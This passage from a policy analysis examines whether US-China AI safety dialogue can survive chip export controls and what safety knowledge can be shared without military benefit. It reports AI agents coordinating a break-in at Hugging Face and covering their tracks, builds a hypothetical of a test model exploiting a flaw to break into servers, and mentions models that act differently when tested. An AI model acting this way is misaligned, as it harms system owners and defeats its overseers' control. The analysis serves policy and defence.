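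The opposite danger for China is that Washington will use an agreement to promote American standards, as Bessent's remarks in May suggested it would. If the two governments adopted an American test and other countries followed, China would have helped its rival win the competition over AI rules. Chinese officials could reduce that risk by insisting that both countries contribute tests, or by comparing results without naming a single approved method.

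Other countries make even a modest agreement harder. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Rules that the two adopt for their own developers would affect everyone who uses those developers' models. A promise to stop releasing certain models would take something away from countries such as Pakistan and Brazil, unlike a promise to report an escaped agent, and the US and Chinese governments would have to explain it to the countries they are trying to win over.

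The September commitments avoid these problems because they don't cover open-weight models, censorship, licences or the UN. The exchange on testing that Bessent described in November would be more delicate. Two teams can compare how they measure a model's ability to make a weapon without deciding whose method other countries should use. But once they decide which models are safe enough to release, they are choosing between the two countries' products as well as their rules.

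## Whether talks have survived restrictions in practice

The commitments of September 2026 are modest enough for two rivals to keep. It is less clear whether the two governments will go on meeting when one of them tightens a restriction, but their behaviour since 2022 offers some evidence. Beijing has twice broken off security talks with Washington in that time, both times over Taiwan, and has never openly done so over a chip rule. Washington has eased technology restrictions several times in the same period, usually as part of a trade deal.

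### Talks that Beijing broke off over Taiwan

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August, China cancelled calls between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea, according to its foreign ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It also suspended cooperation on climate change and several kinds of police work.

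Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restart the military contacts, and the defence policy talks resumed at the Pentagon in January 2024 after a 17-month break. The meeting on safety at sea followed in April, and the commanders did not speak until September. But the freeze was never complete, since the two countries' defence ministers met in Cambodia in November 2022 and climate talks restarted after Biden and Xi met in Bali that month.

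BIS issued its first big chip controls on 7 October 2022, after the military meetings had already stopped. The controls may have prolonged the freeze, but in 2023 Chinese officials complained more pointedly about the US sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became defence minister that March. The US had sanctioned him in 2018 for buying Russian weapons. Beijing refused to let him hold talks with the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, in Singapore in June 2023, and indicated that Washington should lift the sanctions first.

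This is the closest example of China refusing security talks because of an American restriction. It is unusual because the sanctions were on the man who would have attended the meeting, and relations were bad for other reasons. Xi removed Li in October 2023, so Washington never had to choose between the sanctions and the talks.

The second break was in nuclear arms control talks. The two countries held a rare round on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would hold off on arranging another because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Washington accused Beijing of following Russia's lead (DW, 2024, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*).

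US arms sales to Taiwan may have been more of an excuse this time. US officials had already told reporters that China had declined a follow-up meeting (Wang, 2024, *Arms control consultations with US halted*). *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US* notes that a White House official was urging Beijing as early as January to respond to American ideas on reducing risk. China had never wanted to discuss its arsenal while it was much smaller than the American one, and the arms sales gave it a respectable reason to stop.

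Beijing kept up other contacts. On 25 September 2024, ten weeks after suspending the nuclear talks, it gave Washington advance notice that it was about to test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. That is encouraging for the incident channel, which is meant for warnings of this kind. But this warning was easy to give, because China had planned the test, nothing had gone wrong, and saying nothing could have alarmed another nuclear power.

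### The call China declined in February 2023

Warnings are much harder to give or receive during a dispute. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. Immediately afterwards, the Pentagon asked for a call between Austin and Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, but China declined. Its Defence Ministry said later that week that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

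No technology restriction can explain the refusal. The US Commerce Department added six Chinese aerospace organisations to the Entity List over the balloon on 10 February, after China had refused. The freeze in military contacts since Pelosi's visit probably contributed. China may also have wanted to avoid having to explain itself, and a Chinese defence minister has little authority to improvise because he does not command the PLA.

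This also reflects an older disagreement about hotlines. American officers tend to see them as for use when relations are at their worst, while their Chinese counterparts often treat a conversation as a sign that relations are in order. Some Chinese strategists also think hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Kurt Campbell, Biden's Asia adviser, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotlines to Beijing, they had rung for hours in an empty room.

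For the AI channel, the balloon incident is a more worrying precedent than either suspension over Taiwan. A dialogue that stops for a year can restart with little lost, but an alert about an escaped AI agent is useless if the other side answers it a week later. The balloon incident also shows that a call can fail regardless of how the two countries are getting on over chips, because the incident itself embarrasses the government that most needs to explain and angers the one that has been harmed.

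The AI channel might still work even though the call to Wei did not, because an alert can be a written message that a duty officer reads and passes on without a minister agreeing to talk. The Pentagon was asking for a conversation, but American officials could have sent a note if they had only wanted to tell Beijing where the wreckage was.

### Chip rules that came close to meetings

Each major chip rule of the Biden years came within six weeks of a significant meeting or agreement. The rules of 7 October 2022 were the most sweeping technology controls Washington had placed on China in decades. Biden and Xi still met in Bali on 14 November and reopened some of the contacts Beijing had cut off in August. BIS widened the rules on 17 October 2023, and the nuclear talks took place 20 days later, followed by the Woodside summit.

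In these two cases, Beijing had strong reasons to meet that were unrelated to AI. By November 2022 it was about to abandon its strict Covid policy and wanted a calmer relationship with the United States. In 2023 China's economy was struggling, and Xi used the trip to California to court American investors.

The Geneva talks on AI are harder to interpret. The Chinese delegation attended the meeting of 14 May 2024 despite two US trade measures. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, and on the day of the meeting Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods.

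No second round took place, which is the strongest evidence in this period that restrictions can undermine talks. But Beijing did not say it was refusing one, and the Chinese account of Sullivan's meetings during his August 2024 visit still mentioned a second round. By then Biden had dropped out of the presidential election, and Chinese officials had little reason to put effort into a dialogue that the next president might abandon. The first round had also given them few reasons to want another, since the delegations had come with different subjects in mind and diplomats who handle relations with North America, rather than AI specialists, had led the Chinese side.

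The last test under Biden began on 16 November 2024, when he and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BIS issued its next chip controls on 2 December. Beijing retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, but it did not withdraw the nuclear statement. On 13 December the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation for five years, though Washington had narrowed it to basic research and excluded sensitive technologies.

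The nuclear statement's survival is weak evidence that talks can withstand restrictions. The statement was a single sentence of principle that set up no meetings, so it achieved little and left China nothing to cancel. Repudiating it would also have meant telling the world that China might let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

In these years, Beijing fairly consistently cut off talks over what it saw as political offences, namely Pelosi's visit and the arms sales, and responded to chip rules by restricting mineral exports. Restricting minerals gives it more leverage in a trade dispute because American factories need them, whereas few people in Washington would lift a chip control to resume meetings on safety at sea.

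This evidence should reassure those who want to keep safety talks separate from restrictions, but it comes from years when different officials handled security and trade talks. The AI dialogue of 2026 began within the trade consultations, so a dispute over chips could now stop it too.

### A rule and a summit in the same week

In November 2026 the talks and the restrictions conflicted more directly than ever before. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule just as Trump set out for China, and Lutnick went with him.

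| Date in November 2026 | Restrictions | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Both governments' extensions of earlier suspensions take shape | |
| 10 | | Bessent says he expects an exchange on testing models |
| 13 | | First meeting of the Board of Trade, by video |
| 16 | Commerce issues the remote-access rule | Trump leaves for China |
| 17 | Beijing threatens countermeasures | |
| 18 | | Xi greets Trump at Shenzhen airport |
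| 19 | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet |
| 23 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | |
| 24 | China extends its suspension of a ban on mineral exports | |

Xi had never before met a foreign leader at the airport, according to Ng. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Trump sat at the next day's talks between Bessent and Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the new restrictions. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

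Beijing's decision on 24 November to keep a mineral export ban suspended is more telling than the hug at the airport. Beijing had imposed the ban in response to the American chip controls of December 2024, and it could have retaliated for the new rule by letting the one-year suspension expire. Instead, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at an institute under the ministry presented the extension as goodwill.

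The new suspension, however, lasts only two months. It ends 17 days after the trade truce does, so Beijing can bring the ban back in late January if the truce collapses. China never suspended the part of the 2024 order that bans exports to American military users. It trades away the broad restriction and keeps the military one while it talks, much as Washington says it is doing with chips.

Beijing may have shown restraint for reasons other than a belief in keeping safety and competition apart. China was hosting the summit, and a public row would have spoiled it. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and Beijing wants another extension. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat,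 told AsiaOne that Beijing regards such measures as a normal part of the relationship and has learned to deliver on its promises in stages, so that it always has something left to withhold.

The United States may not have kept the talks and restrictions separate either. Reuters noted that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi. If he wanted the rule as leverage, he was linking the two, and the summit's success is weak evidence that unlinked talks can survive. But the rule more likely came from the Nvidia scandal, which had left the Commerce Department rushing to look tough, and nobody seems to have offered in Shenzhen to soften it.

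It is also unclear which parts of the agenda survived. *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that, before the summit, officials were considering joint testing of advanced AI models. Neither government announced any joint testing afterwards. Joint testing needs far more trust than a conversation between presidents, so a new restriction would probably damage it before other parts of the agenda. But officials drop ambitious proposals before most summits, and nobody has reported that China rejected this one because of the chip dispute.

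### Restrictions that Washington eased

The opposite danger is that Washington gives up restrictions to keep the talks going. It gave some up in 2025, but there were no official AI talks to protect that year.

In April 2025, the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement stopped sales and was expected to cost the company up to $5.5 billion. In June, Bessent told senators that the United States was not exchanging chips for rare earths. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. Lutnick said the next day that the H20 had been part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, and Bessent called it a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in talks with China in Geneva and London.

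Bessent's two statements matter because he now leads the AI talks and says that chips are not up for negotiation. He may have been describing different stages of the negotiation. Officials also had other reasons to allow the sales. Huang had lobbied Trump in person, and Lutnick argued that selling China an inferior chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Officials may have already decided to allow the sales and found it convenient to describe the decision as shrewd bargaining.

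A clearer case from the same summer began in late May 2025, when the US government stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. It lifted the ban in early July, after China had agreed in London to speed up exports of rare earths. Nobody claimed that the software had become less useful to Chinese chipmakers in the meantime. The administration had probably imposed the ban partly to trade it away, so lifting it was a different kind of concession from giving up a long-standing control.

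At the end of September 2025, BIS issued a rule, meant to be lasting, that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced far-reaching controls on rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. They still met in Busan on 30 October, after their negotiators had agreed to suspend both sides' new controls for a year.

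So an American export control helped endanger a summit, and suspending it helped save the meeting. China had other complaints at the time, including new American fees on Chinese ships, and it had probably been preparing the rare-earth controls for months. But this episode is the best support in the record for critics who fear that restrictions will not hold, since the United States suspended the control even though the weakness it addressed was just as serious after Busan as before.

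BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The trade truce expires on the same day, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. China made matching moves on the Monday. It extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and did the same for its measures against 11 companies on a separate blacklist, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

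China's Commerce Ministry said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in the eighth round of trade consultations, the September round that included the first AI dialogue. The same delegations therefore discussed AI safety and arranged to keep an American export control suspended within a few days of each other. There is no evidence that one was traded for the other, and China was already suspending its own measures in exchange for the American suspension. Still, it is hard to call the two subjects separate because they were part of the same negotiating round.

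A week after extending that suspension, the administration issued the remote-access rule. It seems willing to trade away the affiliates rule but not, at least for now, the remote-access rule. No published principle explains the difference, even though both rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around controls through a company with another name or address.

The decision to allow H200 sales fits the pattern of bargaining least well. Trump announced on 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China. He said he had told Xi, who had responded positively. But China announced no concession in return, and the US government was to get a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's lobbying and the government's share of the revenue explain the decision better than diplomacy does. Unlike the suspension of the rule on affiliates,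 the permission has no expiry date.

Trump has also passed up a chance to trade away chip restrictions. On his way to Busan, he said he might discuss Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips with Xi. Afterwards he said the subject had not come up, and the ban on selling them to China stayed in place.

### Cold War agreements under technology controls

For decades, the United States restricted Soviet access to technology while the two countries reduced the risk of accidents. From 1949, Washington and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris, which kept advanced computers, machine tools and electronics from the Soviet bloc. While those controls were in force, Washington and Moscow made three agreements that resemble what the United States and China are attempting now.

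The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, setting up a direct teletype link between their capitals. Eight months earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis, urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. The leaders used the link during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when American aircraft were flying near the Soviet fleet in the Mediterranean and the Americans wanted to explain why.

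Under the second agreement, of 30 September 1971, each country promised to tell the other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The third, of 25 May 1972, set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, such as a ban on simulating attacks on the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

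These arrangements outlasted severe shocks. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter halted sales of high technology and asked the Senate to delay a vote on a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, but the hotline stayed open and the navies continued their annual reviews. The US–China record also suggests that practical arrangements such as AI incident alerts would survive tensions better than ambitious ones such as joint limits on AI.

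However, safety talks and trade restrictions were not fully separate during the Cold War. Washington had begun to relax its export controls in 1969, so two of the three agreements came while the controls were easing. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger openly believed in linkage, and held back trade to encourage Soviet cooperation on other matters. Moscow may have signed partly because it hoped for more trade. When Congress made better trade terms depend on the freedom of Soviet Jews to emigrate, Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975 but kept the hotline and the rules at sea.

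The comparison's main weakness for AI is that the talks rarely concerned the technology CoCom controlled. A rule about how close a destroyer may come to another ship, for example, doesn't affect who may buy an American computer. Even the hotline used commercial cipher machines made in Norway, so neither government had to show the other how it protected its own messages.

In AI, the restricted technology is largely the same technology that poses the safety risks. An American expert might reasonably ask, for safety reasons, how much computing power went into a Chinese model, because more computing power usually makes a model more capable. But the answer would also help BIS estimate how many restricted chips the developer had, whereas a Soviet admiral describing a near-collision did not reveal information that helped enforce technology restrictions.

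By 1963, Moscow had also had 14 years to get used to the controls, and it bought little from the United States anyway. Chinese industry, by contrast, had been buying American chips freely, and BIS has changed its rules for China almost every year since 2022, creating a new grievance each time. Fear also played a larger part in the Cold War agreements. Washington and Moscow had just come close to nuclear war when they set up the hotline, whereas no AI accident has yet frightened Washington and Beijing in the same way.

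### How much the cases can prove

| Case | Restriction or shock | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China cancelled military talks; most resumed in 2024 | Little else at first; later sanctions and the balloon |
| October 2022 | First large chip controls | Biden and Xi met in Bali | China wanted calmer relations |
| February 2023 | US shot down a Chinese balloon | China declined a call | Military contacts already frozen; embarrassment |
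| October 2023 | Wider chip controls | Nuclear talks and a summit went ahead | China's weak economy |
| May 2024 | Huawei licences revoked; new tariffs | Geneva AI talks went ahead, with no second round | US election; a poor first round |
| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China suspended nuclear talks | The talks had already stalled |
| November–December 2024 | Chip controls 16 days after the nuclear statement | The statement stood | It required nothing |
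| July 2025 | China's limits on rare earths | US allowed H20 sales again | Nvidia's lobbying |
| October 2025 | US rule on affiliates; China's rare-earth controls | Both suspended; summit went ahead | Other trade grievances |
| December 2025 | None | US allowed H200 sales | Lobbying and revenue |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Summit went ahead; AI dialogue unconfirmed | Trade truce; China as host |
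| 1963–1972 | CoCom controls | Three US–Soviet agreements | Fear of nuclear war; easing of controls |

Washington tightened chip restrictions within six weeks of a meeting or agreement five times (in 2022, 2023, May 2024, December 2024 and 2026), and China did not walk out. If each new restriction had an even chance of causing a walkout, five in a row without one would happen only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), so chip rules probably do not usually end talks. But the record is quite compatible with one chip rule in four ending a dialogue, since the same run would then happen about 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵).

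Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the five cases as independent and equally good tests. The December 2024 case hardly tested whether talks can survive restrictions. Officials also choose when to issue rules and may avoid the moments when talks are most fragile, so the cases may be ones in which talks were already likely to survive.

A count of walkouts also leaves out talks that continue with less substance. China could send junior officials to the AI dialogue, or drop joint testing from the agenda, without announcing a suspension. Only two of the cases, Geneva and November 2026, involved official talks about AI. Geneva had no second round, and in the November 2026 case no first meeting has been confirmed since the rule took effect.

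The evidence that Washington trades restrictions away is firmer, because the two governments announced the suspensions in October 2025 as an exchange and have since renewed them together. In every known case, though, Washington got concessions on minerals or trade in return. It has not yet had to decide whether to relax a control to keep China talking about AI safety, and Beijing does not seem to have asked it to.

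## Whether safety knowledge can be shared without military benefit

Whether safety talks can be kept separate from restrictions on Chinese military access to AI depends on engineering as well as diplomacy. If American experts teach the PLA something useful during the talks, Washington provides help that its restrictions are meant to deny, even if nobody mentions chips. The size of that risk depends on what the experts discuss.

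In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two ways such talks can leak information. A rival may learn how to build a more capable system, or how capable the other side's systems already are. A conversation may carry only one of these risks. For example, an American who describes how an AI cyberattack might unfold reveals no engineering details, but if the Americans keep returning to the subject, their Chinese counterparts may infer that an unreleased American model has become good at cyberattacks. The Chinese side would also reveal information, and the former officials Chow quoted want talks partly for what Washington would learn.

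### What a military could learn

| Knowledge | What a military could gain | What both countries gain if the rival has it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | A glimpse of a model's abilities and its owner's reaction time | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Descriptions of risks | Hints about unreleased models | Both watch for the same dangers |
| Methods for testing models | Ways to get more out of a model, and a target to train towards | Fewer dangerous models released by mistake |
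| Test results | The rival's weak points and level of ability | Earlier warning of a dangerous model |
| Techniques for making models reliable | Weapons and planning tools that work more often | Fewer accidents and false alarms |
| Ways to protect model weights | Clues for breaking in | Criminals steal fewer models |

Incident alerts come closest to being harmless. Most of their content is out of date within days, and the receiving side could learn much of it from its own damaged computers. Descriptions of risks are also fairly safe if the experts stick to published research.

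Testing methods vary more in how much they could help a military. In October Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test a model, and on how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, according to China Daily. A sandbox that keeps a Chinese model from escaping also protects Americans and has little military use. But a demanding hacking test could help a developer build a model for cyberattacks, because the developer could keep training the model until it passed.

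A model's weights are its trained parameters, so anyone who copies them has the model. Both governments want to keep criminals from doing that. But American and Chinese intelligence services are probably among the most capable thieves that either country's developers face, and detailed security advice would teach a likely thief how weights are protected. Guest and Williams therefore consider it risky to discuss the details of how developers secure weights. Good advice could also make Chinese models harder for American spies to reach.

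### How researchers rank the areas

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the most direct study of the problem, judges areas of research by four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, or help the rival's systems in particular. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

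| Area | Example | A risk the researchers identify | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the standard to its own advantage | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster to build harmful systems | More challenging |
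| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Testers' techniques also improve the model | More challenging |

Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could even agree on standards for protecting model weights, as countries have agreed on standards for cryptographic equipment while building their own versions. This works for encryption because a good system stays secure even when everyone knows its design, provided the key is secret. It would work less well for a laboratory whose security depended on hiding details such as the location of its guards.

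Verification is among the easier areas because the ranking concerns research into methods, which engineers can do without entering anyone's data centre. Inspections themselves require a great deal of trust. To guard against backdoors, the researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations are harder to share safely because a tester has to find the most a model can do. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A government that shared a new technique like this would be giving its rival a way to make models more capable. Sharing tests for false or biased content carries less risk, and writing test questions together is less risky than giving a rival access to the model itself.

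This ranking puts the incident channel among the easier forms of cooperation and the exchange on testing that Bessent promised in November among the harder ones. The ranking is only a rough guide, because it rests on the researchers' judgment and does not weigh each area's benefits against its risks.

Newer work is more optimistic about testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes certain risk evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest" in which competitors lose little by cooperating. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The paper compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete for customers. The comparison fits companies better than armed forces, because Boeing loses nothing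 when an Airbus lands safely, whereas a Chinese drone that works may put the American military at a disadvantage. The paper itself makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

Other recent papers give reasons for caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. An attacker can bring out a harmful behaviour with the same interpretability technique that researchers use to suppress it. The survey recommends holding back some detailed findings but opposes restricting the field. Guest and Williams add that interpretability research seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts, though that was not its purpose.

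*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the US and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would help each government see whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. It would also give each side's military a list of targets and a measure of its rival's strength. Governments have exchanged similar information under arms control treaties, but the proposal goes far beyond what the two countries agreed in September.

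### An example: a notice about a model that attacked on its own

In September, the United States proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes one such incident that had already happened, in which nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face and then covered their tracks.

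Suppose an American company is testing an AI model, and the model finds an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program and uses it to break into servers in several countries. An official drafting a notice to Beijing has to decide which details to include.

| Field | Draft entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | First break-in at 01:10 UTC; the company noticed at 02:40 | Send |
| Origin | A model under test at a private company; no government ordered the attack | Send |
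| Affected systems | 60 servers, including 14 in China, with their addresses | Send |
| Containment | 51 servers cut off from the internet; 9 still running copies of the model | Send |
| Protective steps | Block the listed addresses and switch off remote file transfers | Send |
| The flaw | How the program mishandles certain file names | Hold until there is a patch |
| The method | How the model found the flaw and wrote the attack | Withhold |
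| The model's ability | How often such attacks succeed, and at what cost | Withhold |

Chinese engineers could use the fields marked "send" to protect their networks, and none of these fields would help the PLA build a better cyberweapon. They do reveal a little, because the times show that the company took 90 minutes to notice and the advice to switch off file transfers hints at where the flaw is. A skilled team might find the flaw from that hint, but omitting the advice would leave the servers exposed.

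Whether to share the flaw itself is a harder choice. Disclosing it would let Chinese engineers repair their systems properly and make the message more believable. But until the program's maker issues a patch, anyone who knows the flaw can also use it against American servers. Withholding it would probably keep it secret only briefly, since the 14 servers in China contain traces of the attack. If the switch-off failed and the attack was spreading, the official would have a good case for disclosing the flaw at once.

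The method for finding flaws is much more valuable to a military than a single flaw, which loses most of its value once people install the patch, because the method can be used to find new flaws indefinitely. Beijing does not need the method to stop this attack. Nor does it need the success rate, which the PLA could use to judge how far ahead the American model was.

American law offers a partial model for deciding this in advance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a 2015 law that lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" without breaking competition law, and suggests a similar exemption for AI safety. Under the 2015 law, these indicators can include both a flaw and the way an attacker exploited it. That suits American companies defending themselves against the same attackers, but a list of what can be shared with Beijing would have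 to be narrower. Export rules are also fairly permissive about sharing information on flaws. BIS restricts technology for developing intrusion software, but exempts information exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyber incident.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what information people may share and what recipients may do with it, and prioritizing speed over completeness. Under this advice, the notice would include the containment figures while they are still uncertain and state how uncertain they are. Agents that cover their tracks, as OpenAI's did, may be running on more than nine servers.

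Officials may not always be the ones who decide what to share. Washington has floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Engineers at a laboratory would share information more quickly than a government. They might also be more inclined to explain the method, because that would interest other engineers most.

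### Nuclear locks and the Wolf Amendment

The United States has sometimes shared safety knowledge that a rival could use and sometimes withheld it. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without authority from detonating a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an unauthorised explosion, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

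A lock does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. Sharing the technology may still have had some military value, since a government that trusts its locks can hand weapons to field commanders with less worry. Washington evidently thought sharing was worth that risk.

Sharing nuclear weapon locks became riskier when the locks grew more sophisticated and engineers built them deep into the weapon. The Clinton administration reportedly declined to share them with China in the 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American warheads, even though the benefit of preventing an unauthorised explosion had not changed. AI could present the same problem, because many safety techniques are part of how developers train the model and are hard to explain separately.

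The Wolf Amendment takes the opposite approach by forbidding NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, had it added to a spending law in 2011, and Congress has renewed it since. NASA can get an exception by certifying to Congress, 30 days ahead, that an activity carries no risk of passing on technology or information that matters to national or economic security.

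Some safety cooperation has continued despite the ban on NASA working with China. In early 2021 China gave NASA orbital data for its Mars probe so that the two countries' spacecraft would not collide. The PLA could gain almost nothing from such an exchange. But NASA could plan for the probe's arrival months ahead, whereas an escaped AI agent would leave no time for the 30-day notice the law requires. If Congress wrote a similar law for AI, it would need to exempt incident alerts in advance.

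The ban already affects AI policy, because it also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In 2011 congressional auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The ban does not cover the Treasury, which leads the AI talks.

Nobody knows what NASA would have shared without the ban, so it is hard to say whether it has protected American secrets. It has not stopped China from building a space station or bringing back rocks from the far side of the Moon. The ban's main weakness as a model for AI is that it is based on who the partner is, rather than on what the particular knowledge could do, as the decision on nuclear locks was. A collision warning therefore faces the same restriction as a rocket engine until someone asks for an exception.

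### What unofficial dialogues have exchanged

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the best-known unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, has led the American delegation, as he said at a public event on the talks (Brookings, 2025).

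Their most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the experts see where the two sides' views of risk differ. The glossary is a modest result for nearly five years of meetings, but shared terms would be useful to the governments, which still use different names for their own dialogue. An agreed meaning for "incident" or "loss of control" would help the person answering the incident channel.

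R. David Edelman, the American participant who discussed the talks in Geneva in July, said they rest on "mutual interest" rather than trust. He told Brookings that experts can explore an idea at length while both governments can deny any connection with it. His Brookings colleague Ryan Hass said that some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then progress comes suddenly. Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart on the Geneva stage, makes a similar case for practical cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

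Scientists have gone further in another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed on red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human help and deceiving regulators (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). At an earlier meeting, they called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). Neither statement binds any government.

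Unofficial talks sometimes cover the restricted technology. Experts discussed semiconductors at a meeting in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They still produced a joint text, but they could not grant each other export licences.

Nothing these dialogues have published looks useful to a military, partly because they have mostly produced definitions and principles. They are therefore weak evidence that two sides can safely exchange technical methods. Ordinary research provides better evidence. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The PLA can read all of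 those papers, so an official exchange that covered only published methods would add little to what it knows.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government also learns about Chinese models without asking China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can download open-weight models and test them. Trump's 2025 Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST. CAISI has since assessed several, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST's list of evaluations.

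Some of CAISI's results concern safety, and others concern the competition between the US and China. According to NIST, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese and trailed older American models on cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind the US frontier, did best in mathematics, software engineering and science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

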